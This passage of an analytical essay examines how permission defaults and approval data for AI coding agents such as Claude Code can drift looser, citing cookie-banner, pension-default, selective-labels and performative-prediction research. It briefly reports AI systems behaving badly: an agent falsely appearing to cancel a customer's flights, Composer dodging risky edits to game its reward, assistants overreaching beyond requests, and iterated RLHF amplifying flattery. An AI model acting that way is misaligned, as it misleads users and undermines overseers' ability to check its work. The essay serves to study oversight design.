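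None of these findings means that the action behind the warning is safe. Chrome's users continued past nearly a quarter of malware warnings, and almost all of those warnings were correct. False alarms come closest to justifying a looser default, since they mean that most of the actions are harmless, but a developer has to examine the actions to establish that. For a coding agent, that means checking what the approved commands did, including the few that went wrong, because a 97% approval rate doesn't show whether those few deleted test files or a database.

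## How much of an approval is produced by the default and the layout?

The influence of design is even clearer in cookie banners than in Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, because researchers have tested the same request in several layouts on thousands of similar people and counted the answers.

Cookies are small files that a website saves on a visitor's device. Some store the contents of a shopping basket, and others let advertising companies follow a person from site to site. European Union law requires consent for any cookie that a site doesn't strictly need, and sites use banners to ask for it.

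### One request, many layouts

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, ran three experiments on a German shopping website, with 82,890 visitors in all. In the experiment on choices, the site showed each of nine versions of its cookie banner to about 4,000 people. Some versions listed types of cookie, or the companies behind them, with a box beside each. About 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes started out ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when they started out empty.

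The size of the effect depends on whether one counts the many visitors who left within seconds without touching the banner. Among those who submitted an answer to the banner that listed types of cookie, 83.55% accepted everything when the boxes were ticked in advance and 0.16% when they were empty. Cookiebot, a banner supplier, gave the researchers three million records from about 2,000 other sites, where the figures were 98.84% and 5.59%. The owners of those sites had chosen the settings themselves, so sites with ticked boxes may also have had different kinds of visitors from sites with empty ones.

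Smaller changes to the banner had smaller effects. On a banner whose only button was "Accept", highlighting the button raised acceptance from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile devices and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktop. Adding a link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

Utz and colleagues also asked visitors why they had clicked. Only 110 people answered the survey, but 44 of the 61 who had clicked said the banner annoyed them, and 16 thought the site wouldn't work otherwise. Of the 94 who described what declining would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site. Someone who believes that is agreeing in order to get in, so their click doesn't show that they accept being tracked.

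Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, first checked how common such designs were. The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law, and a dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. They collected 680 banners from the 10,000 most visited websites in the United Kingdom. Only 12.6% put "accept all" and "reject all" on the same page, and 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance. 11.8% met three basic legal conditions: no pre-ticked boxes, rejecting as easy as accepting, and consent by an explicit act.

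They then gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that inserted banners into pages as they browsed normally. Everyone saw eight designs, four times each. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The participants were recruited through personal contacts and a university mailing list, and 40 people are too few for exact percentages. But every participant saw every design, so differences in taste between people can't explain the result.

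Afterwards the researchers showed participants a picture of their own answers, and 25 of the 40 said it didn't fully match what they wanted. They most often blamed the banner's design. Participants chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of 1,280 answers, so people who accepted rarely approved anything specific.

A slanted layout doesn't always change the answers. In a 2021 online experiment reported in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most people agreed to every request whether or not the design pushed them to. Preselecting refusal or making "Agree" harder to reach did move people towards refusing. The most likely explanation is that participants already had a habit of accepting, which left little room to push them further in that direction. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) gives a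 similar warning about banner experiments in general. A trial may find no effect from a slanted layout because years of such layouts had already trained its participants to accept.

Recent field data are scarcer. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2023 behavioral study in which 68% of users ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted all cookies, 5.3% rejected all, and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. A site owner could honestly report an approval rate of 25% of all users, or 83% after leaving out everyone who gave no clear answer.

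Claude Code's permission prompt offers three ways to approve a command and one way to refuse it. Two of the approvals cover more than the command on the screen, while the refusal covers only that request. There may be good reasons for this, since someone who refuses a command usually wants to tell the agent what to do instead. But Anthropic's 97% figure doesn't show how users would have answered if the prompt had also offered a lasting refusal.

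### What Europe and Apple changed

Many of the banners that Nouwens and colleagues found were already unlawful. The GDPR doesn't accept a pre-ticked box as consent, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019 that the older rules didn't either.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to cut the number of cookie banners. One article of its plan would have required websites to obey a signal from the visitor's browser, so that a person could answer once instead of on every site. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, deleted that article when it agreed its own position on 21 October 2026, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The Council would keep banners but exempt six purposes from consent, including counting a site's audience and measuring advertisements matched only to the page being read. After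 a refusal, a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027, and the two institutions then have to negotiate (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Google had asked for the browser signal to be deleted (Heer, *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners*, 2026), while nineteen digital-rights groups want lawmakers to keep it (Euractiv, *Simplification des bannières de cookies*).

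How long a site waits before asking again after a refusal can greatly affect how many visitors accept. Suppose each visitor has a 20% chance of accepting each time the site asks, perhaps depending on how rushed they are, and the site saves acceptances permanently. After one request, 20% of visitors have accepted. After four requests, one at the start of the year and one every four months, 59% (1 − 0.8⁴) have accepted, although nobody's view of tracking has changed. A coding agent that saves approvals but not refusals accumulates permissions in the same way, and does so faster.

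In April 2021, Apple changed the default for whether apps can read an iPhone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Before then, apps could read it unless the owner had found and used the setting that limited this. Now an app must show a prompt with the options "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", and it gets the identifier only if the person chooses "Allow".

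In the first weeks after iPhone apps had to ask permission to track people, the measurement company Flurry Analytics put the share who allowed it at about 4% in the United States and 12% worldwide. Companies that counted only people who had seen a prompt reported much higher figures. By any of these counts, most people didn't allow the tracking that most iPhones had allowed by default a month earlier.

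That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the default, because many people also first learned from Apple's prompt, in blunt words, that apps were tracking them. The prompt's layout may also have increased refusals. When France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025, it objected that users could refuse tracking in one step but had to confirm consent a second time.

### Why people stay where they start

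Unlike prompts and banners, most settings never present users with a question. People tend to keep whatever setting applies if they do nothing, which economists call the *default effect*.

Madrian and Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), the best-known study, examines a large American company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan. Earlier employees had to sign up. From April 1998, the company enrolled new ones at 3% of their pay unless they declined. Participation was 86% among people hired under the new rule and 49% among those hired in the year before it, although the earlier group had had longer to join. Many of the new employees also stayed at 3%, in the cautious fund the company had picked. Hardly anyone had chosen that combination when employees had to decide for themselves, so it's unlikely that so many had suddenly come to prefer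 it.

Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they had to opt out, 82% did. In a third group, which had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. This was close to the opt-out rate, so in this case the opt-in default hid what people would have chosen. Approval can therefore look too low under a strict default, as well as too high under a loose one.

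Johnson and Goldstein's famous comparison of organ donation across countries is hard to interpret. Consent was below 30% in four European countries where people had to opt in to be donors, and above 85% in seven where they were donors unless they opted out. In the second group, however, "consent" meant only that a person hadn't objected, and doctors often asked the family anyway. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donations by about 16%, far less than the difference in recorded consent.

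*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. The average effect of a default was 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 75%. Effects varied widely between studies and tended to be larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones.

Researchers usually offer three explanations for the default effect: effort, implied endorsement and the reference point. The distinction matters here because what we can infer from a user leaving a setting alone depends on which explanation applies.

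Changing a setting takes time and thought. Choukhmane estimates that an opt-out cost of about $250 is enough to explain why workers stay with a savings default, where earlier studies had needed thousands of dollars. If effort is the whole explanation, a user's staying with a default shows only that switching didn't seem worth the trouble. They might have picked the other setting if both had been equally easy to reach.

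People may also treat the default as advice. A new user of a coding agent could reasonably assume that the developer tested the default setting and thinks it suitable. If so, a developer that cites the user's acceptance as evidence is counting its own advice as the user's opinion.

The third explanation is that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size when they judge a change. Someone who starts with permission prompts sees switching them off as giving up protection, while someone who starts without them sees switching them on as giving up speed. Two people who both understand the agent well may therefore still disagree because they started with different settings.

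Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when they worked through endorsement or the reference point. Making the settings menu easier to find reduces the effort of changing a default but leaves those two influences in place.

### How far the evidence has shrunk

Some of this literature has not held up well. Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option available. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 400 results and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. But researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) adjusted the same data for this, and the average fell to 0.04. Maier and colleagues judged the evidence undecided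 for the group of nudges that includes defaults.

DellaVigna and Linos avoided publication bias in *RCTs to Scale* (2022) by obtaining every trial that two American nudge units had run, published or not. The nudges in those 126 trials raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. The units rarely tested defaults, so the comparison is mostly about letters and reminders.

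I would therefore distrust the precise averages, including the 0.68. But publication bias is a poor explanation for the pension or cookie results, because the differences there are very large, and Cookiebot's records come from a company's ordinary business rather than a small trial that might have gone unpublished.

The effects of defaults can also fade over time. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American firms that introduced automatic savings policies, comparing 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment on its own raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Adding automatic yearly increases to plans that already had automatic enrolment raised saving by another 0.2%. On average across the nine firms, the effect was 77% smaller than a simple projection from the first year of employment.

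One reason is that workers who had to sign up for a retirement plan gradually did so. A graph in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment rising from about 25% in the first month to 80% by the twentieth. Another is that many employees changed jobs and cashed out 42% of their balances when they left.

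Another reason is how researchers had measured acceptance. An earlier study reported that about 85% of employees accepted automatic increases, but for most plans it could only count people who hadn't opted out before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually rose. In 21 plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Records from Vanguard, a large plan administrator, show higher rates of around 60%, still well below 85%. A developer who counts users as accepting a new setting because they haven't yet changed it risks overstating acceptance in the same way.

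If users of coding agents also drift towards the setting they want, their choices in the sixth month are better evidence of their preferences than their choices in the first week. But the harm from a bad default doesn't fade in the same way. A worker who joins the pension plan late can save more to catch up, whereas a user who has lost a database can't recover it by switching to a stricter setting.

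### When to make people choose

Because any default will attract people, a planner can choose not to set one. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that required new employees to say whether they wanted to join its 401(k) plan. This raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with leaving people to opt in. Three months after they were hired, employees' savings looked as they would have after thirty months under opt-in enrolment.

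The paper's model explains when it is worthwhile to require workers to choose a savings rate. Each worker has an ideal rate and loses more the further the default is from it. Switching takes more effort on some days than on others, so it can be sensible to wait for a convenient day, but procrastinators wait too long. If workers have similar ideal rates, the planner should set a default near those rates and let the exceptions opt out. If their ideal rates differ widely and they procrastinate badly, any single default leaves many of them at the wrong rate for a long time, and the planner does better to make everyone choose. The case for a default is stronger when people don't understand the options.

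These conditions conflict for coding agents. There is a case for making users choose, because someone building a practice website needs different settings from someone maintaining a hospital's records, and few people go back to a settings menu. But new users know little about how agents fail, so a developer might do best to ask each user once, after a few weeks of work, rather than during installation. Permission prompts are no substitute for that question, because they force hundreds of choices, each about a single command, whereas the employees made one decision about the policy itself.

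In an older model by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, a default savings rate far from what a worker wants can leave a procrastinating worker better off by getting them to act sooner. When the economists fitted the model to four companies, the best default was likely to be one of three rates: zero, the rate at which the employer's matching contributions stop, or the highest rate the plan allowed. A strict permission default might help in the same way by prompting users to find a setting that suits them. But in the model, everyone who opts out moves to their ideal rate, whereas some Claude Code users who tired of prompts turned off every permission check.

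### Recovering preferences from two defaults

If a developer has used only one default, it can't tell from its data whether users kept a setting because they wanted it or because it was the default. Randomly assigning users to one of two defaults helps separate these causes. Goldin and Reck set out the method in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020).

Suppose a coding agent has two settings for commands that use the network: "ask", which prompts the user before each command, and "run", which runs it without prompting. The developer randomly assigns new users one setting as their default and checks which setting they have after a month.

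| Starting setting | Now on "ask" | Now on "run" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 70% | 30% |
| Run | 10% | 90% |

A developer who had tried only "ask" would report that 70% of users were happy with it, while one who had tried only "run" would report 90%.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance. Goldin and Reck also assume that a default only ever attracts people, so that nobody chooses "run" just because they started on "ask". It follows that 30% of users would be on "run" wherever they started, and 10% would be on "ask" wherever they started. The other 60% stay where the developer puts them. Let a be the share on "run" when the default is "ask", and b the share on "run" when the default is "run". Among users whose choice doesn't depend on the default:

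share who prefer "run" = a ÷ (a + 1 − b) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

This figure describes only 40% of users. Support for "run" among all users could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 60% prefer it, to 90%, if all of them do.

To narrow that range, the developer has to assume something about the people who kept the default. Suppose half the users are experienced programmers, of whom 50% choose "run" and 10% choose "ask" under either default. Among the other half, who are beginners, 10% choose each. These numbers produce the same table as before. Among users who made their own choice, support for "run" is 83% for experienced users and 50% for beginners. If these users resemble the rest of their group, support across all users is about 67%. The first estimate of 75% would be too high because experienced users were three times as likely as beginners to choose for themselves.

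The method removes the influence of the default, but a user who chooses "run" because of a mistaken belief still counts as having a clear preference.

The method also needs a reasonable number of people who choose for themselves. The formula can be applied to the cookie banners by substituting accepting for "run" and empty boxes for "ask". In the experiment by Utz and colleagues, about 17% of those who submitted an answer would have chosen the same thing whether the boxes were ticked or empty, and only 1% of that group wanted the cookies. In Cookiebot's records, about 7% would have chosen the same thing with either design, and 83% of them wanted the cookies. Cookiebot's sites hadn't assigned the designs at random, and in both datasets the design may have affected who answered. When nearly every answer depends on whether the boxes were already ticked, small differences of that kind are enough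 to reverse the conclusion.

### When the majority is a poor guide

Even a perfect measure of what most users would choose can lead to a bad default if the harm is rare and severe. Suppose the looser setting saves each of 1,000 users two hours a year, but one of them, whom nobody can identify beforehand, loses 5,000 hours of a company's work. At the end of the year, the other 999 users are two hours better off and would vote to keep the setting. Together they have saved about 2,000 hours, less than half of what the one user lost.

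Someone who knew the odds in advance would choose the stricter setting, because the looser one saves two hours but carries an expected loss of five. If the accident destroyed only 160 hours of work, they should choose the looser setting. The vote at the end of the year would be 999 to 1 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the vote which setting is better.

Knowing the odds won't make a selfish user protect other people. Suppose the agent leaks customers' records, and the customers lose the 5,000 hours while the user loses none. A well-informed, selfish user would choose the looser setting under either default, and Goldin and Reck's method would correctly record that preference. This problem doesn't arise in the pension models, because the worker who saves and the pensioner who spends are the same person. It does arise in contract law, which generally doesn't let two parties bargain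 away the rights of a third. The customers never see the permission prompt, so a developer who wants the default to protect them has to count their losses separately.

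## Does learning from approvals keep loosening the default?

A developer who loosens a default changes the conditions under which users give their next approvals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for people who build agents, suggests learning from approvals as an ordinary design choice. For example, if a user always approves web searches, the agent can stop asking about them. The handbook sorts actions into tiers by risk, but it would let an agent learn the boundaries between tiers from the user's behavior. A developer who follows this advice more than once is relying on approvals that the previous change helped to produce.

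### A model of the loop

Let x be the share of action types that an agent may run without asking. Every few months the developer looks at users' decisions and sets x again:

x(next) = c + g × x

Here c is a constant, the share of action types that users' decisions would support allowing if the agent had been asking about everything. In the earlier formulas, c was the catch rate. The *feedback gain*, g, is how much observed behaviour changes when the default changes by one unit. If g is 0.6 and the developer allows ten more action types in every hundred, users' decisions at the next review will support allowing six more than they otherwise would have. Some gain is likely, because people treat a default as advice and judge changes against it.

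| c | g | x after each review, starting from 0.3 | Where x ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.38, 0.43, 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 1 (everything allowed) |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37, 0.43, 0.49 | 1 (everything allowed) |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.62, 0.43, 0.54 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the default loosens at every review, but by less each time. It approaches c ÷ (1 − g), which is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. A default that started at 0.7 would fall toward the same value. Drift can therefore level off, but 0.5 is still two and a half times the 0.2 that users' decisions would have supported without the feedback.

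If c is positive and c + g is at least 1, x climbs until the agent asks about nothing. The third row shows that this can happen even with a gain below 1. A developer can cause it without any change in users' behaviour by allowing, at every review, the most-approved tenth of whatever still causes prompts, because there is always another tenth to allow. A fixed standard, such as 99% approval, at least lets the process stop before everything is allowed.

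In the fourth row the gain is negative, so loosening the default makes users more cautious, and x swings above and below 0.5 before it settles.

In the invented experiment with two defaults, 30% of the users who started on "ask" ended up on "run", compared with 90% of those who started on "run", so the gain was 0.6. Suppose the developer starts the same share of each month's new users on "run" as ended up there the month before. That share would settle at 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 75%, which matches the result from Goldin and Reck's method. But developers usually ship one default to everyone, and in this example a developer that follows the majority will keep whichever default it began with.

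### One-sided feedback

The model assumes that every review brings new evidence about every type of action, so x can fall as easily as it rises. Permission prompts don't provide such complete evidence, because users can't refuse a command that the agent no longer asks about.

Suppose users would refuse 10% of a certain type of command. Each month the developer samples 20 prompts of each type and removes the prompt for any type with at most one refusal. This type has a 39% chance of passing each month. The developer tests it again each month until it passes, then never checks it again. After six months there is a 95% chance that the agent runs these commands without asking, although users would still refuse 10% of them. If the developer kept sampling and restored the prompt whenever the type failed, the agent would run these commands without asking in only about 39% of months.

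Machine learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which only one of the decision-maker's options reveals the outcome. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives two examples: a court learns whether a defendant would reoffend only if it releases them on bail, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only if it hires them.

An older version is the *apple tasting* problem, which Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 1992. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes someone in a packaging plant who looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten but makes a good one unsaleable, while an untasted apple goes to market whether or not it is rotten. A permission prompt is like a taste because it reveals the user's answer but takes some of their time.

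A mistaken decision can last when it cuts off the evidence that would correct it. If a developer wrongly stops asking users to approve a command, the developer never sees them refuse it, so the default can stay too loose. In lending, the same problem can keep rules too strict, because a bank that wrongly refuses a group of borrowers never sees them repay.

Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) proved in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that a learner who always acts on its best current estimate may never correct itself. In their example, a tenth of all cases belong to a group that the other cases reveal nothing about, and the right decision for that group is a close call. After a small sample, there is a fixed chance that the learner's estimate favors the wrong decision. If that happens, the learner stops collecting data on the group, and its expected losses grow for as long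 as it runs.

Helmbold and colleagues' remedy is to taste some of the apples that look fine, at random, and to do so less often over time. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies this to a model that decides when to consult an expert, with a separate schedule for each kind of action because some are much more common than others. A coding agent would need the same separation, since a random sample of all its commands would contain thousands of file listings and hardly any changes to a live database. Developers can also choose what to examine, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) analyses that situation.

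Even a learner that checks as well as possible makes more mistakes than one that sees every answer. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) showed that for some problems, the expected number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit with full feedback but grows with the square root of the number of decisions with one-sided feedback. For a million requests, that is on the order of a thousand mistakes. Random checks aren't always worthwhile, either. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filters by Sculley in which a simple greedy strategy did better than Helmbold's method, and they recommend checking where the estimate is most uncertain.

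### Harm that approvals don't record

An agent that keeps asking can still collect misleading answers if users can't see what went wrong. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested small language models that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In the customer-service test, the judge was a second model that read the customers' reactions. Google's Gemini played the customers, who could not see the company's database.

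The judge classified the reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it had not done so. After 30 days, the larger of the two models completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Some of that decline had another cause, since models trained only on real successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. The contrast was clearer on airline tasks, where models trained on customers' reactions fell from 25% to 2%, while those trained on true outcomes rose from 28% to 35%.

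Kongsilp ran each version only three times, with simulated customers, and nightly training changes a model far more than a new default changes a coding agent. But the source of the error is the same in both cases. A user who approves a command and sees the task finish has no reason to complain about a deleted backup if they haven't noticed it's gone.

Shopping tests, in which simulated users knew whether a purchase was right, went better for a while. With the most careful version of the judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, compared with 63 for training on true outcomes. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. Kongsilp couldn't explain the decline. The careful judge accepted only about two lessons a day, but other runs had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

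Complaints are lopsided for a similar reason. A user interrupted by a prompt knows at once what happened and which company to blame, while one whose agent leaked a password may notice the harm only months later and may never connect it to the leak. Customers whose records leaked don't use the agent, so they don't answer its satisfaction surveys. Users who do answer may be content for the wrong reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people preferred and trusted flattering models, and gave good ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

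Together these features turn drift into a *ratchet*, a process that loosens a rule easily and seldom tightens it again. Users approve prompts and complain about them every day, but evidence that a prompt should be restored is rare, late or held by someone else.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a general theory of such loops. A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default on a loan charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains its model on data that its own rates have altered.

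Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining settles down. Their condition has three quantities. The first, ε, is how far the data can shift when the model's settings move by one unit. The second, γ, is how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best settings. The third, β, is how strongly the slope of that error reacts to a change in the settings or the data. Retraining converges to a single point if

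ε < γ ÷ β

Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if the data respond weakly to the model, compared with how firmly they determine the best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance by at most ε × β ÷ γ, which corresponds to g in the loop model. If ε reaches γ ÷ β, retraining may never settle.

Retraining that never settles can swing back and forth instead of steadily loosening the default. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts a half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. A developer who removed prompts after every quiet quarter and restored them after every accident could produce the same pattern. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this field, describes methods that slow retraining and prevent large jumps. In the loop model, smaller steps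 can reduce these swings, but they only delay steady loosening.

Retraining settles on a *performatively stable* model, which is one that stays the same when retrained on the data it produces. A model is *performatively optimal* if it does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would on its own data. In a biased-coin example, the stable setting is μ ÷ (1 − ε), where μ is the bias without feedback. This has the same form as c ÷ (1 − g), but the optimal setting is μ ÷ (1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25, while the optimal setting is 0.33.

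Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal points lie close together when the feedback is weak enough. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable point can also be the worst one available. In a simple case of its example, a setting θ has a true loss of −0.25 × θ², so settings far from zero are better. Each retraining picks the best possible setting for the data collected under the previous one, but this multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and so on towards zero, where the true loss is highest.

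If a developer counts refused permission prompts as errors, a default that allows everything will stay in place. An agent that never asks for permission gets no refusals from the user, so the developer has no errors to correct at the next review.

Chatbot developers run a comparable loop when they repeat *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, train the chatbot to score well on it, and then have people judge the new answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the theory to this process and finds that the guarantee of convergence doesn't generally hold, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the chatbot's behaviour. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show how errors can build up. The chatbot produces poor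 answers that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those answers reinforces the overrating. Standard training doesn't account for the chatbot's influence on the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues prevented the problem in a small language model by adding a penalty for that influence.

### What pushes the other way

Feedback from users can also make a system more cautious, as it did with Chrome's quieter notification prompts. Cursor trains its Composer coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward. Without that correction, the model would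 have made far fewer edits.

Mistakes that people notice can have the same effect. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites earlier research in which a few visible errors reduced trust in an algorithm by more than the evidence justified. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) went back to checking an AI's work after it cited an article that didn't exist. People can also limit their exposure to a system. In the mathematical model of *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), someone who gradually uses a recommender less drifts back to their original opinion.

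Loosening a default may even improve the rest of it. If an agent stops asking about routine commands, users may read the remaining prompts more carefully, which was also the argument for cutting prompts in Windows. Anthropic has evidence that people become less careful as prompts accumulate. Its paid testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests, though a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command.

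The proportion of dangerous requests matters as well as the total number. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which malicious emails made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. People were worst at detecting them when they were rarest. Removing harmless prompts makes dangerous ones a larger share of what remains, which should help users notice them. An automatic filter that blocks most dangerous commands before the user sees them makes dangerous prompts rarer, and may leave users less able to spot the few it misses.

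Fewer prompts improve protection only if the gain in attention outweighs the dangers that no longer reach the user:

new catch rate × share of dangers still prompted > old catch rate

Suppose users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, and the developer then drops some of the prompts. If the dropped prompts covered 5% of the dangerous commands, users must catch 14.3% of the rest to catch as many as before. If the dropped prompts covered half, users must catch 27.2% of the rest, double the original rate. A developer who drops prompts by approval rate alone doesn't know which case applies.

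*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found no sign that seeing fewer prompts restored people's attention. The assistant in the experiment took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action themselves allowed 40.3% of those seven. People who wrote rules first saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but they allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because anyone who had banned a type of action never saw a prompt for it. Even counting those automatic blocks, the rule-writers stopped only about 40% of the overreach, compared with about 60% for people who reviewed every action.

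A third group gives a fairer test, because a model screened the actions and passed only ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. These participants saw fewer prompts, and a much larger share of the prompts deserved a refusal, yet they allowed 46.1%. The session may have been too short to show a benefit. People who saw all 18 prompts spent less than two and a half minutes on them, so the kind of fatigue that Anthropic measured might not have set in.

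### Telling the cases apart

According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users may have become more permissive because of what they had already allowed. They may equally have been getting round to a setting they had always wanted, like the employees who joined their pension plans late. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about people who keep choosing the same content, since their choices may reflect an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both.

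The random assignment that Goldin and Reck's method uses can also measure the gain. If one group starts with a default of 0.3 and the other with 0.5, and their later decisions support defaults of 0.38 and 0.50, then the gain g is (0.50 − 0.38) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.6. Traffic engineers can estimate a gain for speed limits in much the same way.

Refusal rates need careful interpretation, because the mix of prompts changes along with the default. Suppose users approve 99.5% of routine requests, which make up four fifths of the total, and 87% of the others. The overall approval rate is 97%. If the agent stops asking about the routine ones, the rate drops to 87%, even though nobody has changed how they decide. A developer could easily mistake this drop for a sign that users are paying attention again, so it has to compare the same types of action before and after the change.

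Learning from approvals also requires separating good refusals from bad ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), prompts that explained an action's consequences cut approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 24.2%, but also cut approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, the overall approval rate would fall by about six points, almost entirely because of the legitimate requests. That figure would hide the much larger improvement on unsafe requests.

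Planted requests, like those in the app-store experiment, solve this problem. Anthropic's test changed only the text of a prompt, so nothing harmful could run whatever the tester chose. But a developer would need about 1,100 testers in each group, each shown one planted command, to reliably detect a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 18%.

| Case | Successive changes to the default | Refusals when the agent spot-checks allowed actions | Catch rate on planted commands that still cause prompts |
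|---|---|---|---|
| Drift that settles | Get smaller | Low and steady | Roughly unchanged |
| Ratchet | Continue in one direction | High for some types, or never measured | Unchanged or falling |
| Restored attention | Get smaller or reverse | Low | Rising |

Spot checks only record what users would refuse, so a developer also needs to track the effects of the actions it allowed. It needs to do this for long enough to catch delayed damage, and to include damage to people who don't use the agent. Wu and colleagues note that a complete permission system must let users revoke permissions they have already granted. A developer likewise needs to be able to remove permissions from the default if it finds that they cause harm. Before it loosens the default for everyone else, it also needs to keep some users on the stricter setting as a comparison group.

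## What happened when Windows, road agencies and hospitals followed observed behaviour?

Before coding agents existed, Microsoft had to decide what to do about Windows prompts that users nearly always approved. American road agencies had a similar problem with speed limits that most drivers broke, and hospitals with drug warnings that doctors dismissed. There is enough public evidence from all three cases to check whether following people's behaviour kept loosening the default.

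### Windows

Windows Vista, released in 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC). About 75% of Windows machines had only one account, with full administrator rights, so any program the owner ran could change the whole system. A virus could turn off the firewall, for example. Vista gave these owners ordinary rights for everyday work and separate administrator rights for system changes. When a program needed administrator rights, Windows dimmed the screen and displayed a request for the owner's approval.

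In October 2008 Ben Fathi, the vice president responsible for the core of Windows, published data on Vista's prompts in *User Account Control*. People with administrator accounts at home approved 89% of the prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update, Service Pack 1. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some didn't remember seeing one. Fathi wrote that Microsoft worried that people were answering out of habit because there were so many prompts.

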